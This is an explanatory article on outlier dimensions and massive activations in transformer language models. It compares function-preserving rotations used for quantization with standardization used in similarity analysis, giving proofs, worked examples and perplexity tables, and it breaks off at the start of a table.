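# Rotating versus standardizing outlier dimensions: which corrections keep an analysis faithful to a transformer's computation

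## What are outlier dimensions, and what are the two ways of correcting for them?

Outlier dimensions are a handful of positions in a language model's internal vectors that hold far larger numbers than the rest. They appear in most transformers, the family of neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. When engineers try to store a model's numbers in very few bits, a few huge values use up the precision, so they usually rotate the vectors and adjust the model's weights to keep its outputs the same. When researchers compare the model's internal vectors, the same few values dominate the comparison, so they usually rescale or delete the large positions in a saved copy of the vectors and leave the model unchanged. Whether either correction keeps an analysis faithful to what the model computes depends on how a transformer handles its vectors.

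### The residual stream and its normalization

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and a few thousand in current models. Each number is a coordinate, or dimension. As the token passes through the model, every layer reads from its vector and adds to it. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream, a view that draws heavily on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

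A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token separately. Both follow the same pattern, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out for the Llama models:

$$x \leftarrow x + F(\mathrm{norm}(x))$$

The block normalizes a copy of the vector *x*, applies *F* to it, and adds the result to *x*. *F* always begins and ends with multiplication by a weight matrix. After the final block, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by an output matrix, which gives a score for every possible next token.

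Two kinds of normalization are common. RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen models use, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain $g_i$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

The older LayerNorm does much the same after first subtracting the average of the token's *d* coordinates. Because a weight matrix comes straight after the normalization, we can multiply the gains into that matrix and set them all to 1 without changing any output. This is called folding the gain.

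Normalization does not remove outliers. Before applying its gains, RMSNorm divides every coordinate of a token by the same number, so a coordinate fifty times larger than its neighbours stays fifty times larger. The outlier also makes the other coordinates smaller after normalization, because it increases the number that divides them.

### What a large coordinate spoils

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits by rounding them to a few allowed values times a shared scale. Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, describe a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 neighbouring numbers shares one scale. Each number is divided by the scale and rounded to the nearest of 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Under the standard rule, the scale is one quarter of the largest power of two that does not exceed the largest magnitude in the block.

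Suppose the block's values lie between −1.5 and 1.5. The scale is 0.25, so 0.7 rounds to 0.75 and 1.5 is represented exactly. If one of the 32 values is changed to 100, the scale rises to 16. The 100 then rounds to 96, a tolerable error, but everything smaller than 4 in magnitude rounds to zero, including the other 31 values.

The trouble with comparisons has the same root. The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, write it as a sum with one term per coordinate:

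$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

In the last layer of XLNet, a 2019 model, one coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If two vectors both have 180 in that coordinate, it adds 32,400 to their dot product, while an ordinary coordinate typically adds less than 1. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the vectors' lengths, so a few coordinates can determine its value.

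### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose typical size or variance across tokens is far larger than that of the others. Timkey and van Schijndel's name for it is "rogue dimension". Everyone draws the line somewhere different. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, ran 50,000 text fragments through each model and counted a coordinate if its median value fell among the top 1% of all magnitudes in the layer. By that rule the last layer of Llama 3 8B has 12 outlier dimensions out of 4,096, on average about 12 standard deviations above the mean magnitude. OLMo 2 13B has 24, at about 11 standard deviations. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, used a cruder rule, any coordinate that ever exceeds 6, and got 20 to 60 per typical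 layer out of 1,280 in a small model of their own. Counts from different papers are not comparable. (Why the large values sit on single coordinates at all, when the model could spread them over many, is a separate puzzle, for which Elhage and colleagues tentatively blame the training algorithm.)

Massive activations are different from outlier dimensions, although the two are easy to confuse. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* for single values that exceed 100 and are roughly a thousand or more times the median of their vector. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. Massive activations appear in that model at only two coordinates (1415 and 2533) and two tokens (the first token and the first full stop or line break), so a text has at most four of them. Their values barely vary between texts. The same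 researchers also looked for coordinates that are large across many tokens and found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

Massive activations and outlier dimensions also appear at different depths. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to the fourth of its 64 blocks. That block writes them into the residual stream, where they stay nearly unchanged until block 62 cancels them by writing the opposite values. Consistent with this, Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layers, where they counted their outlier dimensions.

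Massive activations account for the most extreme values. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, recorded the largest value in each of 24 open models. It was 17,664 for Qwen3-8B and 696,320 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, while the newer Qwen3.5 models stayed in the hundreds or low thousands. Engineers can use these maximums to see how wide a range the arithmetic has to cover, but they don't measure how large a coordinate is at an ordinary token.

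Papers use the terms "outlier dimension" and "massive activation" inconsistently. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and used the term "outlier dimensions". Chen and colleagues found nearly the same peak, 7,968, and concluded that it isn't a massive activation because the rest of that token's vector is also large. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) applies "massive activations" to large values that appear at every token in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, which are outlier dimensions in the sense used here. Li and Subramani also report a peak of only 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B, although Sun, Canziani and colleagues found massive activations in that model. The difference is probably because Li and Subramani recorded only one chosen word per sentence, so they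 would often have missed a spike at the first token.

### The two corrections

The first correction is a rotation. Write a token's vector as a row *x* and pick an orthogonal matrix *Q*, meaning one with $QQ^\top = I$, which keeps all lengths and angles. Replace *x* by *xQ* throughout the model. A weight matrix *W* that reads from the residual stream becomes $Q^\top W$, and the rotation drops out:

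$$(xQ)(Q^\top W) = xW$$

A matrix that writes to the residual stream is multiplied by *Q* on the right, so that what it adds is already rotated. *DFRot* (Xiang and Zhang, 2024) lists the changes for each matrix in the Llama design. The query, key and value matrices of attention take $Q^\top$, as do the two input matrices of the feed-forward block and the final output matrix. The last matrix of each block takes *Q*, as does the table that turns tokens into vectors. Rotating before each normalization must also give the same result as rotating after it, which is true of RMSNorm once its gains are folded into the matrices that follow. The whole change is then function-preserving, meaning that every input gives the same output as before, up to rounding.

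Engineers favour Hadamard rotations, whose entries all have the same size, $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 coordinates, such a rotation spreads a single value of 100 across all of them, adding or subtracting about 1.6 at each. If all the other coordinates lie between −1.5 and 1.5 before the rotation, the largest value in a block of 32 drops to 3 or 4, and the scale from the earlier example falls from 16 to about 0.5.

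The second correction works on a saved copy of the activations. Standardization replaces each coordinate by

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate *i* over a sample of tokens. LayerNorm looks similar on paper, but it averages over the coordinates of one token, whereas standardization averages over the tokens for one coordinate. The blunter variant is removal, which sets the coordinate to zero or drops it. Timkey and van Schijndel did both: they removed the top one, three or five coordinates to find out how far cosine similarity depended on them, and they recommended standardization as the cure. The habit is still alive. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, who rank eight models by the spread of their activations, reduced the weight of outlier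 dimensions as a check and report that the rankings held.

A two-coordinate example shows the difference. Let *x* = (10, 1), and suppose the next layer takes its dot product with the weights (1, 1), which gives 11. A Hadamard rotation turns *x* into roughly (7.8, 6.4) and the weights into (1.41, 0), and their dot product is still 11. Suppose instead that we standardize *x*, and that over the sample the first coordinate has mean 9 and standard deviation 2, while the second has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Then *x* becomes (0.5, 2). The first coordinate, which contributed 10 of the original 11, is now the smaller one, and the old weights would give 2.5.

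This second kind of correction leaves the model's function unchanged, because nobody puts the corrected vectors back into the model. The name "function-altering", which people sometimes use for it, is therefore misleading. But the vectors being analyzed are no longer the ones the next layer receives. If someone did put them back without adjusting the weights, the model would behave differently, perhaps drastically. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero during a run, its average accuracy on five standard question sets fell from 69% to 37%.

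Rescaling can still preserve the function if the weights compensate. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, in general, an invertible linear change to a plain layer's activations leaves the output unchanged if the next layer's weights absorb the inverse, and that a shift does too if the bias also absorbs it. Some quantization methods rescale coordinates and adjust the weights in this way. Standardizing the residual stream is harder to undo because the model normalizes the stream before applying the weights. That normalization divides by a length that standardization has changed by a different factor for each token, so no fixed set of weights can compensate. Removing dimensions is worse because it discards their values.

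Neither correction works well for massive activations. Xiang and Zhang found that rotation reduces the rounding error of ordinary tokens but does little or nothing to reduce it for tokens with massive activations, and that random rotations without the Hadamard structure increase it for those tokens. Less obviously, standardization can almost erase a coordinate for ordinary tokens. If a coordinate is 2,500 at one token in a thousand and varies around zero by about 0.5 at the rest, its standard deviation over the whole sample is about 79. After standardization, the rare token is still more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, while the variation among the others has shrunk to less than 0.01.

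### Two meanings of "faithful"

Whether an analysis is faithful to the model can mean two things, and the corrections fare differently under each.

Under the *invariance test*, an analysis has to give equivalent answers for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, applied such a test to gradient scores, which engineers use to decide which attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) to remove from a model. Multiplying a head's query weights by some number and dividing its key weights by the same number changes the gradients but not the model's output, so the scores depend partly on which of the equivalent sets of weights the model happens to use. In one text classifier, this rescaling changed four of the 22 heads selected for removal. One pruned model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, although the two models had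 made identical predictions before pruning.

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes an audit for claims about numbered coordinates. The audit treats findings from the original and rewritten models as equivalent if they agree once mapped back to the original coordinates, even if the coordinate numbers have changed. For example, coordinate 17 in one copy of a model may be coordinate 203 with its sign flipped in another, and a claim about coordinate 17 can still hold once the number and sign are updated.

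The *effect test* instead checks whether the differences an analysis reports match differences in model behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) did this by collecting models that differ in behaviour, for instance in their accuracy on unfamiliar data, and computing the rank correlation between those differences and the ones a similarity measure reports. Popular measures can do badly on this test. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), for example, is a widely used score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes work in which researchers altered a network's activations to produce CKA values chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the network's behaviour. The survey also found that few researchers had studied the link between similarity scores and behaviour.

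An analysis can pass one test and fail the other. Plain cosine similarity gives the same score before and after any rotation, since rotations preserve lengths and angles, yet Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominate it are not the ones that dominate the model's predictions. For the opposite case, suppose that deleting coordinate 1415 from LLaMA2-7B's saved activations gave a similarity score that tracked the model's behaviour perfectly. A Hadamard rotation of the model would leave its outputs unchanged, but coordinate 1415 would now be a mixture of all 4,096 old coordinates. Deleting it would remove only a small part of each old coordinate, including the original 1415.

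## Why can a model's activations be rotated without changing its outputs?

Rotating a model's activations can leave its outputs unchanged because RMSNorm divides a vector by a multiple of its length, and rotation doesn't change that length. Every other operation on the residual stream is a matrix multiplication or an addition, and there the weights can absorb the rotation. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* and called the property computational invariance. It holds for every orthogonal matrix *Q*, whatever the model has learned.

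### Following one token to the logits

The proof starts by folding the gains. Write $N(x)$ for RMSNorm without its gains, which is just *x* divided by its root-mean-square size, and $\mathrm{diag}(g)$ for the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A block multiplies the normalized vector by its first matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, and we can regroup the product:

$$\big(N(x)\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,W_{\text{in}} = N(x)\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W_{\text{in}}\big)$$

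So folding multiplies row *i* of $W_{\text{in}}$ by $g_i$, and from here on $W_{\text{in}}$ stands for the result. The gains of the final normalization go into the output matrix $W_{\text{head}}$ in the same way. (Some models use one table both to embed tokens and to score them. Folding changes only the scoring copy, so the model then needs two tables.)

Without gains, normalization lets a rotation straight through:

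$$\|xQ\|^2 = xQQ^\top x^\top = \|x\|^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N(xQ) = N(x)\,Q$$

We replace the embedding table $E$ with $EQ$, each block's first matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ with $Q^\top W_{\text{in}}$ and its last matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}Q$, and the output matrix $W_{\text{head}}$ with $Q^\top W_{\text{head}}$. We also multiply by $Q$ any bias that a block adds to the stream, and leave the biases inside the blocks unchanged.

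Take a token whose embedding was $x_0$. It now enters the model as $x_0Q$. The first block normalizes it to $N(x_0)Q$ and multiplies by $Q^\top W_{\text{in}}$, which gives $N(x_0)W_{\text{in}}$, exactly the numbers the original block would have computed. The same goes for all the other tokens, so an attention block finds the same queries, keys and values, and a feed-forward block finds the same neuron activations. Call the block's result *z*, just before its last matrix. The block adds $zW_{\text{out}}Q$ to the stream:

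$$x_0Q + zW_{\text{out}}Q = (x_0 + zW_{\text{out}})\,Q = x_1Q$$

After the first block, the stream therefore still holds the original vector times *Q*, and the same argument applies to every later block. At the end, *Q* cancels when the model computes its scores for the next token, called logits, as $N(x_LQ)\,Q^\top W_{\text{head}} = N(x_L)\,W_{\text{head}}$.

A two-coordinate example shows why the gains have to be folded into the weights before rotating. Take *x* = (7, 1), gains (0.5, 2) and weights (1, 1). The root-mean-square size of *x* is 5, so normalization gives (1.4, 0.2), the gains turn this into (0.7, 0.4), and the weights give an output of 1.1. Folding changes the weights to (0.5, 2), and the output stays 1.1. A Hadamard rotation then turns the normalized vector into about (1.13, 0.85) and the folded weights into about (1.77, −1.06), which still gives 1.1. If we rotate without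 folding, the gains multiply mixtures of the old coordinates, and the output is 0.8.

The whole residual stream has to share one *Q*, because each block adds its output to its input and the two must be in the same basis. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) derives this constraint and shows that a model can use a different *Q* at each block if extra matrices are added to the path that carries the stream past the block. Ashkboos and colleagues added such matrices in SliceGPT to rotate each block separately, after finding that the activations at different blocks were not aligned. Each extra matrix adds a multiplication at run time.

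To shrink models, Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the stream so that its first coordinates held most of the activations' size, then deleted the last ones. Cutting 25% from the width of Llama-2-70B this way raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 3.32 to 4.60. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model that always chose evenly between four tokens would score 4.) When they instead deleted the smallest rows or columns without rotating, perplexity rose into the thousands after just a few deletions. Because the rotation doesn't change the model's outputs, all of SliceGPT's increase in perplexity comes from the deletion.

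### Turning LayerNorm into RMSNorm

GPT-2 and BERT use LayerNorm, which subtracts each vector's mean. This removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), and a general rotation moves that direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason that rotating a vector before LayerNorm does not give the same result as rotating it afterward. Van Nierop, leaving aside the learned gains, finds that the two results match only for rotations that keep the all-ones direction fixed.

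The remedy in SliceGPT is to subtract the average earlier. Subtracting it is the same as multiplying by the matrix $M = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}^\top\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the all-ones row, so with gains $\alpha$ and learned offsets $\beta$

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = N(xM)\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha) + \beta$$

The vector *x* is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the blocks have written so far. We can therefore multiply the embedding table, every writing matrix and every writing bias by *M*. Each term then has mean zero, so LayerNorm's mean subtraction has no effect. We fold the gains into the next matrix as before, and account for the offsets by adding $\beta W_{\text{in}}$ to that matrix's bias. The resulting model has plain RMSNorm and the same logits, and we can rotate its activations freely.

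The conversion changes the residual stream by subtracting the same amount from all of a token's coordinates. No block could have used that amount, because each block's input first passes through a LayerNorm that removes it.

### Why the weights cannot absorb a rescaling

Standardization rescales each coordinate of the stream, and the weights cannot undo that. To prove it, suppose we replace *x* by $xA$ for some matrix *A*. For normalization to let *A* through as it lets *Q* through, $xA$ must be a fixed multiple as long as *x*, whatever *x* is:

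$$\|xA\| = c\,\|x\| \quad \text{for every } x$$

Squaring both sides gives $x(AA^\top - c^2I)x^\top = 0$ for every *x*. The matrix in parentheses is symmetric, so it must be zero. Hence $AA^\top = c^2I$, and *A* is *c* times an orthogonal matrix. If *A* is diagonal with entries $s_i$, every $s_i$ must equal *c* or −*c*. A rescaling that passes through normalization therefore multiplies every coordinate by the same factor, apart from signs, and doesn't change the ratio of an outlier's magnitude to those of its neighbours.

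Changing the next matrix generally can't compensate for a rescaling $S = \mathrm{diag}(s)$ with positive, unequal entries. We would need a matrix $W'$ with $N(xS)W' = N(x)W$ for every *x*. If *x* is zero everywhere except in coordinate *i*, normalization removes its size, so the rescaling has no effect and row *i* of $W'$ must equal row *i* of *W*. This is true for each *i*, so $W' = W$. But if *x* has equal nonzero values in two coordinates with different scale factors, and zeros elsewhere, the rescaling changes its direction. This changes the output unless the two corresponding rows of *W* point the same way.

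Suppose the weights are (1, 1) and the rescaling divides the first coordinate by 10. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each give 1.41 before the rescaling, and both weights must stay at 1 for them to give 1.41 afterward. With those weights, (1, 1) gives 2 before the rescaling but 1.55 after it, so no choice of weights preserves all three outputs.

Subtracting a mean from the stream, the other step in standardization, also fails, because a token whose vector equals the mean would end up with length zero.

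The proof covers every possible vector, but a model's tokens produce only some of them. If a rescaling changed the lengths of all those vectors by nearly the same factor, dividing the weights by the $s_i$ and multiplying them by that factor would nearly preserve the model's outputs. An exact result requires applying the rescaling after the normalization. *DOTResize* (2025), a method for merging neurons with maps that are invertible but not orthogonal, splits each map *T* into a rotation *Q* and a triangular matrix *R*, then applies *Q* before the normalization and *R* after it. If *T* only rescales coordinates by positive factors, *Q* is the identity matrix, so the entire rescaling happens after the normalization.

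Behind the normalization, rescaling is harmless. If *u* is the normalized vector, then

$$\big(u\,\mathrm{diag}(1/s)\big)\big(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W\big) = uW$$

Gain folding is the case in which *s* equals the gains. SmoothQuant, a 2023 quantization method, uses the same identity with other factors. *ConQuR* (Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri, 2026) describes SmoothQuant as moving the difficulty of rounding from the activations into the weights. At this point in the model, the weights could even absorb a full standardization. If we subtract a mean $\mu$ from *u*, adding $\mu W$ to the next bias restores the output. So it matters whether a researcher standardizes the residual stream itself or the normalized vectors that a block receives.

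### Which changes survive if the gains stay separate?

Published model files usually store the gains separately, and Sweeney worked out which rotations preserve the function if they stay that way. Let *G* be the rotation and $g'$ the new gains. The normalized, rescaled vector has to come out as the old one times *G*, which requires $\mathrm{diag}(g)\,G = G\,\mathrm{diag}(g')$. Entry by entry, this reads

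$$g_i\,G_{ij} = G_{ij}\,g'_j$$

so $G_{ij}$ is zero unless $g_i = g'_j$. If the old gains all differ, each column of *G* has room for a single nonzero entry, and orthogonality makes that entry 1 or −1. *G* can then only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. Folding sets every gain to 1, so the condition always holds and all rotations become available.

In five public models, Sweeney found that up to 345 coordinates in a single normalization shared a gain with another coordinate. But all the normalizations take the same stream as input, so two coordinates can mix only if their gains match in every normalization, and Sweeney found no such pair. The original form of LayerNorm also subtracts the average, which rules out flipping individual signs and leaves only reordering the coordinates and flipping all the signs together.

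Sweeney checked the theorem on seven models by applying random permitted changes and comparing logits on a few inputs. The largest difference was 0.000128, in Llama-2-7B-chat, which is about what 32-bit rounding would produce. As a control, Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2, which has LayerNorm, and a logit moved by 105.8. In another control, leaving the writing biases untransformed in a version of TinyLlama with added biases moved a logit by 10.1. None of these controls applied a dense rotation to a model with unfolded gains, so we have a proof for that case but no measurement.

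### What is free inside the blocks

A rotation of the residual stream leaves the vectors inside the blocks untouched, but those vectors have freedoms of their own.

| Vectors | Changes that the neighbouring weights can absorb |
|---|---|
| Values, within one attention head | Any invertible matrix |
| Queries and keys, without rotary position encoding | Any invertible matrix, with a matching inverse on the other side |
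| Queries and keys, with rotary position encoding | A turn and a rescaling within each pair of coordinates |
| Feed-forward neurons with the GELU function | Reordering |
| Feed-forward neurons in gated blocks | Reordering, plus a rescaling or sign flip of the ungated branch |

An attention head averages the value vectors of earlier tokens and multiplies the average by an output matrix. Both steps are linear, so we can apply any invertible matrix to the values and cancel it by building its inverse into the output matrix. The values can therefore be rescaled as well as rotated without changing the head's output. When several heads share one set of values, they must also share that invertible matrix, as *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) points out.

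Queries and keys are used only in a dot product, which determines how much attention one token pays to another. Multiplying the queries by *A* and the keys by the inverse transpose of *A* leaves every dot product unchanged. Rotary position encoding, which the Llama and Qwen models use, rules out most choices of *A*. It rotates each pair of coordinates in the query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, and applying *A* before or after that rotation must give the same result. For a head with 128 coordinates, a general rotation has 8,128 adjustable angles, but rotary encoding leaves only 64. Bento and Seabra judged that too few to help against outliers.

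Feed-forward neurons can be rotated least freely. The block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons before the function and rotating them back afterward generally changes the result. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If a Hadamard rotation first turns (1, −1) into (0, 1.41), ReLU leaves that vector unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Neurons can therefore be reordered and, for some functions, rescaled, but they can't be mixed.

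Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) tested this catalogue in practice in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. If two independently trained networks differ partly because they use different internal coordinates, aligning those coordinates should make it possible to average their weights. They report that reordering neurons was often not enough for transformers. When they also rotated the residual stream and reordered and mixed heads, they found paths between GPT-2 models along which the loss rose little or not at all.

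### QuaRot

These freedoms are most useful to engineers. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used them to run Llama models with 4-bit weights, activations and stored keys and values.

They first fold the gains and rotate the residual stream with a Hadamard matrix whose columns or rows they have given random signs. This goes entirely into the weights and costs nothing at run time. Outliers inside the blocks need more work, because the stream's rotation never reaches them:

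- The neurons of a feed-forward block have a fixed basis, so no earlier matrix can rotate them. QuaRot applies a Hadamard transform while the model runs, after the nonlinearity, and builds the inverse into the block's last matrix.
- For the values, the weights absorb a rotation within each head. A second transform, at run time, mixes across heads, and the output matrix undoes both.
- For queries and keys, rotary encoding stands in the way. QuaRot waits until the model has applied it and then rotates both at run time, which leaves their dot products unchanged.

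Hadamard matrices are useful for rotating activations because a fast algorithm can apply them in about $d\log_2 d$ steps, compared with $d^2$ for an ordinary matrix. Ashkboos and colleagues measured that the transform added at most 7% to the running time of a 4-bit layer.

Up to this point nothing has changed in the model's outputs. Then comes the rounding. QuaRot gives each token one scale, the token's largest magnitude divided by 7, and rounds every coordinate to a whole multiple of it. The perplexities on Wikipedia text show what this costs:

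| Model | Before quantization | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.50 | 6.10 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.88 | 4.90 | 5.40 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.33 | 3.79 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.14 | – | 8.16 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.86 | – | 6.66 |

With QuaRot, Llama-2-70B's perplexity rises by 0.47, and its average accuracy on six question sets falls only from 77.1% to 76.0%. On Llama-2-7B at 4 bits, SmoothQuant has a perplexity of 83, compared with 8.37 for QuaRot with equally simple weight rounding. The QuaRot results in the table use a more complex rounding method. QuaRot does much worse on the newer models. Llama-3-70B's perplexity more than doubles, and its average accuracy drops from 79.9% to 69.2%.

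### Exact before rounding, different after it

Rotation alone preserves the function a model computes, but a model that is rotated and then quantized only approximates the original. The same rounding without the rotation would give a quite different approximation. Rounding treats each coordinate separately, so, like the nonlinearity, it does not commute with a rotation that mixes coordinates.

Bento and Seabra's experiments show both halves. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B in the same way, except that one also learned a rotation. At 16 bits both had a perplexity of 9.56. With 4-bit weights, the plain copy went to 27.69 and the rotated one to 16.76. (They measured perplexity on a single passage of 2,048 tokens, so small differences mean little, but this one is large.)

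The choice of rotation also has no effect on a model's outputs until its values are rounded. When Ashkboos and colleagues replaced QuaRot's Hadamard matrix with a random orthogonal one, the 4-bit perplexity of Llama-2-7B rose from 6.10 to 7.45. Good results at 4 bits therefore show that a basis is convenient for rounding, not that it is a more natural description of the model.

### Learning the rotation

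Because every rotation preserves the model's outputs exactly, engineers can search for the one that leaves the model most accurate after its numbers are rounded. SpinQuant, a 2024 method, trains the rotation on the loss of the quantized model. This takes a lot of computation, and Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *DartQuant* that it also overfits the sample of text used for training. In their test on newspaper text, the original Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 37.9, compared with 38.2 using a rotation tuned on other text from the same collection and 45.1 using one tuned on Wikipedia.

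DartQuant optimizes the rotation using only the activations, without the model's loss. It minimizes the sum of $e^{-|x_i|}$ over the rotated coordinates, which pushes small values away from zero. Because a rotation cannot change the vector's length, the large values must shrink. Shao and colleagues report that this took 47 times less computing time than earlier methods on a 70-billion-parameter model, and that it could run on one consumer graphics card in about three hours.

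ConQuR rotates activations toward the corners of a hypercube, where all coordinates have equal magnitude. In a $d$-dimensional vector of length 1, the largest coordinate magnitude is at least $1/\sqrt{d}$, and it reaches this minimum only at such a corner. Thrash and colleagues alternate between finding the corner nearest to each rotated activation and using an exact formula to compute the rotation that brings the activations closest to their corners.

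The benefit of searching for a better rotation depends on the model. Thrash and colleagues compared the methods with 4-bit weights and activations, averaging perplexity over three collections of text. On Llama-3-70B, which scores 6.19 unquantized, QuaRot's fixed rotation gave 13.26, SpinQuant 9.31, DartQuant 8.31 and the better version of ConQuR 8.25. On Llama-2-7B, all the methods scored between 18.7 and 20.3, compared with 16.9 for the unquantized model, and Xiang and Zhang's DFRot did best. Lower perplexity also does not always mean better answers. Bento and Seabra's rotation, learned during training, improved the perplexity of a 4-bit Llama-2-7B from 8.22 to 6.73, but the model's average accuracy on five reasoning tasks fell from 60.4% to 59.4%.

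### When rotation makes rounding worse

All these methods assume that an outlier reduces the precision of the whole vector. In microscaling formats, such as the one Frumkin and colleagues describe, an outlier reduces the precision of only the 31 other numbers in its block, but rotating the full vector spreads the outlier into every block.

In the earlier example, one of 4,096 coordinates is 100, and the rest lie evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. With one scale for the whole token, as in QuaRot, the squared rounding errors add up to about 3,070 without a rotation and about 150 after a Hadamard rotation. In the microscaling format, they add up to about 76 without a rotation and about 160 after it. The rotation reduces the error in the block that contains the outlier, but it also doubles the scale in most of the other 127 blocks, whose values were small before.

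Real activations have more than one outlier, so the balance varies between models. Still, small blocks provide much of rotation's benefit on their own. In Bento and Seabra's tests with 4-bit weights and activations, an unrotated Llama-2-7B had a useless perplexity of 2,397 with one scale per token, but 8.22 with one scale for every 128 values.

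## Does rotation repair a similarity measure, and does standardization survive rotation?

Rotation does not repair a similarity measure, because it preserves all lengths and angles. It spreads an outlier over every coordinate, but an outlier that dominated cosine similarity before the rotation dominates it just as much afterward. Standardization does change the angles, but it does not survive rotation, because the size of the change depends on the model's coordinates. It can therefore give different answers for a model and its rotated copy, even though the two compute the same function.

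### What a rotation keeps

Collect the vectors of *n* tokens as the rows of a matrix *X*. The dot products between all pairs of tokens form an *n* × *n* table called the Gram matrix, $XX^\top$. Rotating the model turns *X* into *XQ*, and the Gram matrix stays the same:

$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

Lengths, distances and angles all follow from the dot products, so they stay the same too.

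Rotation changes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the coordinates vary together across tokens, to $Q^\top \Sigma Q$. The eigenvalues stay the same, because if $\Sigma v = \lambda v$, then $Q^\top v$ is an eigenvector of the new matrix with the same $\lambda$. These eigenvalues are the variances along the principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variance as possible. If one direction accounted for 60% of the variance before the rotation, one direction still does afterward, but it no longer lines up with a coordinate axis.

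Rotation does change statistics that treat each coordinate separately. A Hadamard rotation shrinks an outlier and lowers kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme values dominate. Kurtosis here is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square, which gives 3 for a bell curve centred on zero. For a vector with a single nonzero value among 4,096 coordinates, the rotation lowers kurtosis from 4,096 to 1. Low kurtosis helps with rounding, but it doesn't measure the angles between tokens.

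The XLNet outlier has an average value of 180, which gives two unrelated tokens a cosine of about 0.986 if the vectors have 768 coordinates. A Hadamard rotation spreads the outlier across all the coordinates, adding about 6.5 in magnitude to each, with the same pattern of signs for both tokens. Each coordinate then adds about 42 to the dot product, for a total of 32,400, the same as before the rotation. Someone checking for outlier dimensions would now find none, but the cosine would still be 0.986.

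Rotation also mixes only coordinates, never tokens, so a token with a very long vector keeps that length. In LLaMA2-7B, a token with an activation of 2,600 still has a vector about that long. In quantization, too, these tokens remain a special case after rotation. Xiang and Zhang kept the tokens with massive activations, often fewer than one in a thousand, at 16 bits and rounded the activations of the rest to 4. For LLaMA3-8B this lowered perplexity from 10.54 to 7.83 with a random rotation and from 8.20 to 7.82 with a Hadamard rotation, so those few tokens accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two rotations. (They rounded the vectors after normalization, which gives every token the same length, so the result concerns rounding and not length.)

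### Four tokens and two answers

For example, suppose four tokens have the coordinates A = (10, 1), B = (10, −1), C = (14, 1) and D = (14, −1), where the first coordinate is an outlier dimension. The rotation sends (*x*, *y*) to ((*x* + *y*)/√2, (*x* − *y*)/√2), and the next layer's weights absorb it.

The rotation changes the means from 12 and 0 to 8.49 each, and the standard deviations from 2 and 1 to 1.58 each.

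| Token | Original | Original, standardized | Rotated | Rotated, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
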